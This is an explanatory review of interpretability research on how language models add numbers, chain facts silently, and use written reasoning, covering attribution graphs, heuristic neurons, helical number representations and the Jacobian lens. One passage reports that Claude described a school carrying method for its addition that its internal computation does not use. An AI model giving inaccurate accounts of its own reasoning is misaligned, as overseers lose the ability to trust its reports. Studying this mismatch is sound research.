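Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add while learning to predict text of every kind. Lindsey and colleagues traced its answer to 36 + 59 with an attribution graph and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

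The key features work like entries in a lookup table. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The network needs intermediate features like these because no feature can detect "the digits add up to 5" in one step. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The four digits contribute the same total whether they are paired as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 or as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both of the first pairs must therefore also be active for at least one of the second, and neither of those adds up to 5.

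When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The first digit was unchanged, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In an academic citation, the feature helped Claude predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic and isn't just a memory of written sums.

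The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in school, but the graph for this conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the training process built its method of adding separately. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it does it. (Steps that a model writes before answering are a different matter, because it can use them to reach the answer.)

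Lindsey and colleagues examined a few prompts closely and don't say what share of Claude's addition their account covers. Other groups have tried to estimate the share explained in open models.

### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models: GPT-J, Pythia (6.9 billion weights) and two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" for all four basic operations, with numbers that each fit in one token. By patching components one at a time, they found that a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later MLP layers produce the answer.

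They then replaced everything outside this circuit with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained:

*faithfulness = (score with the circuit only − score with nothing) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with nothing)*

For the 8-billion-weight Llama, this averaged 0.96 on the problems that the model gets right. Reaching that score took only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of these MLP layers.

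Many of the neurons follow rules that a person can recognise. For 226 − 68 = 158, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if its activity overlapped enough with what the rule predicted, so the matches were often imperfect.

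Each rule raises the scores of many numbers a little, so no single rule gives the answer, but the correct number usually gets the highest total score. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

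### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-J, the same Pythia model and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Inside the models, the vector for a number *a* closely followed a pattern with nine components: *a* itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This pattern is called a generalised helix, because a point that circles while moving steadily along a line traces a helix. The periods make sense for decimal numbers. A period of 10 tracks the last digit, and a period of 2 tracks whether the number is even.

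To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted either the whole internal state for the right number or only its nine-component helix approximation. The whole state raised the right answer's score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, which is 86% as much, and a polynomial with the same number of components raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

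They propose that the models add using the "Clock" algorithm, much as Nanda's small network does. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a + b*, and later layers turn it into a token. With just 1% of its neurons working normally, GPT-J could still answer 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with values calculated from the helices kept about 75% of that performance.

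Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helices for *a* and *b* go in and the helix for *a + b* comes out, but they could not isolate the computation in between, which is the most important step. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. They add that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this step either, and that other researchers found some one-layer networks using a different method, nicknamed "Pizza". The evidence for the helix was weaker in Llama than in the other two models, and on some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary with the same number of components.

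### One calculator for sums, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) got closer to this missing step while studying questions like "What month is six months after August?" Llama 3.1 treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Since it represents the months in a circle, one would expect it to go six places round instead, as Nanda's network would.

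They demonstrated this by patching between tasks. They ran Llama on "6 + 8 =", took the part of its layer 18 internal state that carries the sum, and inserted it into an unrelated question about months. Llama answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they inserted the state from the August question into an ordinary sum, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted number, with or without the extra hundred, in more than 60% of cases.

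Llama often computed the right sum even when it answered with the wrong month. If asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, it must add 20 to 10, because October is the tenth month, and then convert 30 to June. Patching revealed the right sum in 63% of the questions like this that Llama got wrong. In those cases, the error was in converting the sum to a month.

At layer 18, Llama's addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Layer 18 is one of 32 layers, and Llama still needs the rest of the network to process the numbers and produce the answer.

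The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 6 + 8, the group with period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, and the group with period 10 also gets 4. The sum 14 fits both. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, explains why the short periods are useful. On the circle with period 100, 17 is so close to 16 and 18 that a little noise could confuse them, but on the circle with period 2, odd and even numbers are as far apart as possible. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with period 2, Llama's answers shifted towards the neighbouring numbers.

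Llama's neurons can also multiply, because each one takes the product of two different readings of its input. In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for each number, which gives the kind of product that trigonometric identities need. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 mix both numbers in both readings, so this only partly solves the puzzle.

Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer Llama's answers by moving points around them. The company also suggests, but did not test, that Llama reuses one calculator because it has a limited number of weights for many related tasks. *Assign and Add*, a May 2026 study of a small transformer, similarly found that one circuit adds both plain numbers and variables that stand for numbers.

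### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues say that these models have no algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they have one, called the Clock algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and the same Pythia model, so they can't both be right if they mean the same thing by "algorithm".

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a narrow rule on its own, but it also responds to a wave with period 2. Claude's feature for "ends in 6" picks out one point on a circle with period 10, and its rough-size path plays the same role as the longest period and the straight line. The 28 neurons in Llama connect the two descriptions most directly. Each responds to a simple pattern that Nikankin and colleagues could call a heuristic, yet each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points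 to the sum on that group's circle.

Language models still differ from Nanda's network in two ways. First, waves account for less of their computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas recover about three quarters of the performance of the neurons they describe, and Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, that simple waves don't describe well. Second, language models are less reliable. GPT-J fails on a fifth of two-digit sums and does worse on larger numbers, while Nanda's network is almost perfect. These models seem to have a general method that many specialised neurons carry out imprecisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

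The method a network learns also depends on how it is given numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, how the software splits numbers into tokens determines whether the waves appear. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers and does represent the carried digit, using a space placed before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, whose training data never forced them to carry systematically.

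All of the experiments on large models above used numbers that fit into a single token. Longer sums require carrying from one token to the next, and models from 2025 made many of their mistakes there. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), accuracy fell as the numbers got longer in every leading model tested. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed by lining up the digits wrongly or by getting a borderline carry wrong, for example carrying a 1 when the digits added up to only 9. These two kinds of error made up 87.9%, 62.9% and 92.4% of their mistakes respectively. The borderline errors were largely independent of one another, so the chance of a correct sum fell with each extra borderline carry, much as it falls with each extra token in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined the model's internal state during such errors. When a wrong carry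 made a digit off by one, that state was usually close to the boundary between two digits. Other errors were scattered further away and must have a different cause. A model that holds the carry as an approximate quantity would be more likely to confuse 9 with 10 than 5 with 14, which would not be expected of a model that carried the way children learn to.

### Why larger models began to add

None of these accounts explains why GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers perfectly with 175 billion weights but got only about half right with 13 billion. The researchers chose models that can already add, so they can explain how those models add but not what smaller models lack. GPT-J, with only 6 billion weights, scores better than the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 did, though with different prompts.

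Nanda's training explanation doesn't carry over easily either. It depends on a network being trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, first memorising the answers and then discarding them. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change of method in Pythia and didn't find one. They examined saved copies from update 23,000 to the end of training at update 143,000 and found that the final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the rules that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. However, the copy from update 23,000 was the earliest they found that was good at arithmetic, so they didn't see how the ability began.

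Larger models don't automatically learn the school method of addition. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained models with 10, 20 and 100 million weights on addition, and further trained an existing Pythia model with a billion weights on the same task. None learned the digits in the order people work them out.

More plausibly, larger models do the same thing with less noise. If more neurons serve each circle, the model should confuse neighbouring numbers less often. Accuracy on each digit would then rise gradually with size, while the score for whole answers would appear to jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula predicts. This fits the errors on long sums, but it is an inference, because these studies didn't compare the precision of the circles in models of different sizes. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) examines whether larger models learn more because they have more capacity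 and their tasks interfere less with one another. One of its tests uses modular addition and counts how many frequencies stand out in the residual stream at each layer. That links a model's size to a mechanism, but in an artificial task and not in a model that learned to add from ordinary text.

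## Reasoning in several steps without writing them down

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and then from Texas to Austin. If it answers immediately, without first writing "Dallas is in Texas", it has to do both steps while computing a single token.

A correct answer doesn't prove that models reason in several steps. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model could have learned a direct link between them without representing Texas.

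### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They then drew an attribution graph of this one prediction. Each node is a feature, from a dictionary of 30 million, that was active at a certain position in the prompt. Because the method holds fixed where the attention heads attend, the input to each feature in the substitute model is a plain sum:

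*input to a feature = sum of (activity of each earlier feature × strength of its connection) + direct effects of the prompt's words + error terms*

The error terms are whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. They make the substitute's output match Claude's exactly on this prompt, but they have no readable meaning. Since every input is a sum of contributions, the researchers could work backwards from "Austin", keeping the largest contributions at each stage and dropping the rest.

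After they grouped similar features, the graph showed two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and capital-city features together then activated features that promote "Austin".

The researchers then tested this on Claude itself. They recorded the California features from a version of the prompt that mentions Oakland, then switched off the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although the features for some places that weren't American states had to be switched on more strongly than usual. If Claude had relied only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features would not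 have changed its answer.

The graph also contains such a link, running directly from the Dallas features to the Austin ones. Claude apparently uses this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas at the same time. The swaps show that the two-step route can override the shortcut, but not how much each contributes when nobody intervenes.

Few graphs are this clear. The researchers report success on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Claude does. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

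### Knowing two facts and failing to join them

Models often fail at two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated singer is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether naming this song rather than another made Stevie Wonder easier to detect in the model's internal state. They also checked whether strengthening the internal signal for Stevie Wonder moved the answer towards the one the model gives when asked directly about his mother.

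For some types of question, there was evidence of the full two-step route in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for identifying the singer but only moderate for using his identity to find his mother. Larger models showed clearer signs of identifying the singer, but not of using the result.

Some of the successes could still come from shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a stricter test that left out questions a model could probably answer by association. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The intermediate answer in the Dallas question is an American state,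 which is similar to a country, so that question may be unusually easy.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reason for the failures. In a prompt about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model identifies John Lennon in its early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes him. It looks up the spouse in later layers, at the end of the prompt. Each layer runs only once per token, so if the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his spouse have already run.

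To test this, they took an internal state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so the model could process it a second time. In the best case, this corrected more than half of the answers a model had got wrong. They counted a question as corrected if any of the many combinations of layers worked, so the figure exaggerates how easily one could repair a model this way. The result still suggests that many of the failures came from the order of the steps rather than from missing knowledge.

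Training can also store a fact where a later reasoning step cannot use it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from combining them. The models learned to combine facts only through grokking, long after they had memorised the training examples. Even then, they failed to combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The first reasoning step used facts stored in the lower layers, but the second needed facts stored in the upper layers, and nothing in training had led the models to store a second copy of the isolated facts there.

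Large models have a similar weakness. When researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, the models could not combine two of these facts without writing out the steps. They could sometimes silently combine an invented fact with one they knew from pretraining. No text had ever contained that combination, so the models could not have memorized it, which makes this clean evidence that large models can reason silently in two steps. Facts from pretraining may be easier to use because they appeared in many contexts and are stored in more than one place in the model, but this experiment didn't test that.

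### The Jacobian lens

The Dallas graph required an enormous dictionary and much grouping by hand. Anthropic's researchers have since found an easier way to look for intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of words.

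A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a function changes when someone nudges each of its inputs slightly. Here, the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at one layer and position. The outputs are the numbers in the final layer's stream, at that position and all later ones. In a model whose vectors have 768 numbers, the table would have 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. The researchers calculated it for a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, and took the average:

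*lens for a layer = average of (change in the final state ÷ change in the state at that layer)*

*score of each word = output matrix × rescaled (lens × internal state)*

The output matrix is the one the model already uses to choose its next token. The lens essentially replaces the remaining layers with their average effect.

The internal pattern for "spider" has a general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. In a question about a spider's legs, it also helps to produce the answer "8", and a Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix the two effects. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts mostly cancels out the link to "8" and leaves the general tendency to say "spider".

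An older tool, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to earlier layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. On a question with the intermediate steps "color" and "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens showed all three words in order. Another tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, and gave "red" from 38% of the way through. This training makes it better at forecasting the answer, but also means it tends to miss the intermediate steps.

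The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a vector, the direction in the internal state that tends to make the model output that token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so mixing enough of these vectors could reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states built from only a few of them, typically at most 25, in positive amounts. The J-space component of a state is the mixture of this kind closest to it, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space.

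In Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, this component explained at most 10% of the variation in internal states. The readings made sense from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly showed the next token.

The researchers built the lens to find things a model could say, so it is expected to find words. To test whether the model also reasons with these representations, the researchers changed them.

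### Changing the middle step

When Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the internal state contained, swapped the two amounts at every position, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed a step that the model had planned but not yet written. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes a couplet about a soldier marching into the night with a line that ends in "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" when the model began that line. When they replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

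On a set of 50 two-step questions, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The criterion was demanding, since the new answer had to become the model's first choice, but the results still leave 30% or more of the trials unexplained.

In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the answer, which fits a computation that goes from the animal to the number. If exchanging animals instead changed the answer because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

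Another control tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the internal state. For each intermediate concept, the researchers collected prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. They averaged the model's internal states on these prompts and subtracted the average for all the concepts. This gave them a representation that didn't depend on the lens. They split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and repeated the exchange on 90 questions:

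| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the new representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically made up only 10–15% of the representation, yet it had more than twice the effect of the rest. The last row suggests that the outside part's influence came mostly from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that the model reasons with these representations and doesn't just display them.

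Longer chains appear to work the same way. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. A test that did not use the lens, patching in average internal states for other numbers, changed the answer at the same depths. This order also makes Biran and colleagues' explanation more plausible, because few layers remain for another step once the model has 42.

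In Sonnet 4.5, the lens also showed the word "doubled" on this problem. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 3 × 21 + 7. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the most likely answer also became 70, but when they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, because the model then doubled 63. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so inserting 63 can't simply have pushed the model towards a particular output.

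For the addition at the start of the problem, however, swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the model seems to add the two numbers outside the J-space. This would be consistent with other models, in which specialised neurons carry out addition.

### One concept in several questions

The parts of Claude's network that look up different facts about a country evidently use the same representation of it, rather than a separate one for each kind of question. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts that all mention France but ask for different things, and in each they replaced the model's representation of France with its representation of China. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, adds that the currency changed to the yuan.

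Results were weaker in the full test, which covered 192 exchanges across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer came first in 76 of them, or 40%, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, the exchanges worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries, in some for months, rarely for animals and never for numbers. The spider example comes from a category that did badly in this test, though the test prompts named the animal, so the model didn't have to infer it.

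Exchanges mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the results with numbers: the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the words for them. The gap between countries and numbers resembles the one Yang, Kassner and colleagues found between countries and years. Nobody has tested both how well models join facts and how easily the link can be put into words on the same questions, so it is not yet clear whether models join facts better when the link is easy to put into words.

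The model can also keep intermediate results apart from what it is writing. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the copied sentence. When the model also had to concentrate on something unrelated, such as citrus fruit, the answer appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95%. The fruit and the answer rarely appeared at the same token.

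### What survives without the J-space

Some tasks use information without sending it through the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. When they asked it for a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text, too. Results were similar for all eight passages they tried.

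The researchers saw the same split with text that has a fixed line width. A model needs to keep track of a line's length to know when to start a new one, but no numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was continuing such text. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length, which the model gave as 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed "F" to "S".

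The broadest test removed most of the J-space's contents. At every position, the researchers found the ten most active lens vectors and set the internal state's component along each to zero. They left alone any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would have stopped it from giving its answer. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of the test, each over a different range of layers.

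Removing much of the J-space from Sonnet 4.5 cut its accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model remained fluent and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, finding answers in a given passage and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers and sonnets, it did much worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell far less when the model could write out its working, possibly because written steps do some of what the J-space otherwise does.

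Anthropic's summary is only partly right to list recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. With much of the J-space's influence lost, multiple-choice scores held up, but Sonnet 4.5 fell well below Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge with free-form answers. Recognising a fact in a list of options may be easier than producing it. In any case, the abilities that survive and those that fail don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning.

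Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic" and the damaged ones "flexible". They admit that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into, and suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. But that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The results for line lengths are more informative, because the model needs the same information in each task and only how it must use that information changes.

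### How much the lens misses

Each standard lens vector stands for a single token, so the lens shows words like "photosynthesis" and "blackmail" only as fragments such as "phot" and "black". Concepts without a short name may not show up at all. The researchers built a variant that covers about 12,700 common words of any length. To make a vector for a word, they averaged the model's internal states at the end of passages leading up to that word and compared them with the states for other words. With this variant, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the variant sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

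The lens also lists words without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear with no sign of which belongs to which. The researchers can't make sense of some readings and haven't measured how often this happens. When they used the lens to draw an attribution graph of the arithmetic problem above, most of the influence on the answer ran through the remainder, the part the lens can't name. The lens is therefore better at finding intermediate results than at explaining how the model computes them.

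Anthropic invited outside researchers to review the work, including Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113 and now heads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he writes that he is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful though imperfect access to it.

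Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for some of the two-step results. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might separately activate a general "Frenchness" and a request for a capital. Adding the two could give Paris without a step that first finds France. He thinks this is unlikely for Claude because, in the layers where one would expect the intermediate step, exchanging the country worked better than exchanging the answer.

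Nanda's own replication was inconclusive. He and two junior researchers fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, using 25 text sequences. The multilingual results held up well, and so did a test in which the model has to recognise a misspelled word. But on two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, as the simpler explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The tests on arithmetic and poetry failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

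Nanda says he replicated the core claims. This seems fair for the claim that the lens finds meaningful concepts that the model uses, but it is too generous for silent reasoning in several steps, where the evidence from the lens still comes almost entirely from Claude. Other people can now check this more easily, because Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets anyone try the method on open models, and a Hugging Face collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, provides lenses for eight of them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and say they don't know whether small ones have a J-space, so that result limits how widely their findings apply but doesn't contradict them.

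Nanda's group also made an unexpected finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry that at first look like prose, the lens showed a token that means "what does this mean". When the researchers pushed the internal state away from this phrase and three similar ones, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often. These findings are preliminary and come from a few selected prompts, but they suggest that a model may represent what it needs to work out as well as the results.

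### A comparison with the brain, and the question of training

The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the human brain in which many specialised systems work separately and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues use the term to describe how information moves through the model. They take no position on whether Claude has any subjective experience.

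In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, see many parallels but also point out differences that matter for reasoning. Activity in the brain can circulate for as long as a problem requires, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly make up for this, as in the arithmetic example, and that a model can also continue its work from one written token to the next.

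They were also surprised by the J-space's apparent capacity of about 25 concepts, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. Further tests narrowed the gap. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, the J-space filled with dozens of related words, including some the model hadn't yet read, so many of the 25 concepts probably describe a single topic.

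Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the J-space helps connect items separated by a gap. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude sequences whose first word determines the last, for instance "violin" and "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for Claude to supply the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

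None of this explains why training produces a J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a model that had only been through pretraining, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. They don't know when in pretraining it appears, or whether it appears suddenly.

Nanda has a guess about why it consists of words. If many parts of a network need to exchange the concept "basketball", they must all use the same direction for it, but any direction would work. Training keeps pushing the network towards the direction that makes it output "basketball", because that is the next word in some texts. Pushes in other directions vary from text to text and would tend to cancel out.

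## Writing out the steps before answering

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the state's capital, "Texas" becomes part of its input, and the model only has to find the capital of Texas. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, write long chains before they answer. Researchers widely agree that this improves the answers, but they disagree about whether the text also explains how the model reached them.

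### What a written step adds

A model tracking five numbered cups through a list of rearrangements must apply each instruction to the order left by the previous one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list requires more layers than it has in one pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after every instruction, each pass has to handle only one rearrangement. The next pass takes the written order as input and can use all the layers again.

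*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that each compute a value from one or two earlier ones. A transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens, one per gate. For each gate, attention fetches the inputs, the MLP layer combines them, and the model writes the result, which later steps can look up.

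According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length.

The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of *n* tokens:

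| Written steps | For 1,000 input tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| About log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing new |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any power of *n* | A million for *n*² | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These proofs show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered transformer, and the claim that the cups need written steps rests on a standard but unproved conjecture. The limits also concern inputs that grow without bound, so they don't rule out a model with many layers doing a few steps without writing them out, as Claude does.

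Li and colleagues also tested the idea by training small transformers on a version of the cups problem. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote the intermediate orders solved the task. Because seeing those orders in training could have explained the improvement, the researchers trained another group to predict the same orders along the way, but didn't let the models read them back. This group also failed, so the benefit came from reusing the results.

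### The size threshold of 2022

Step-by-step prompting became popular through Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. (Jason Wei also led the paper that defined emergent abilities.) They put eight solved problems in the prompt and compared examples that gave only the answer with examples that gave the steps first. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the results were as follows:

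| Model | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion weights | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The researchers concluded that writing out the steps helps only in models with around 100 billion weights, and they called it an emergent ability. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered immediately.

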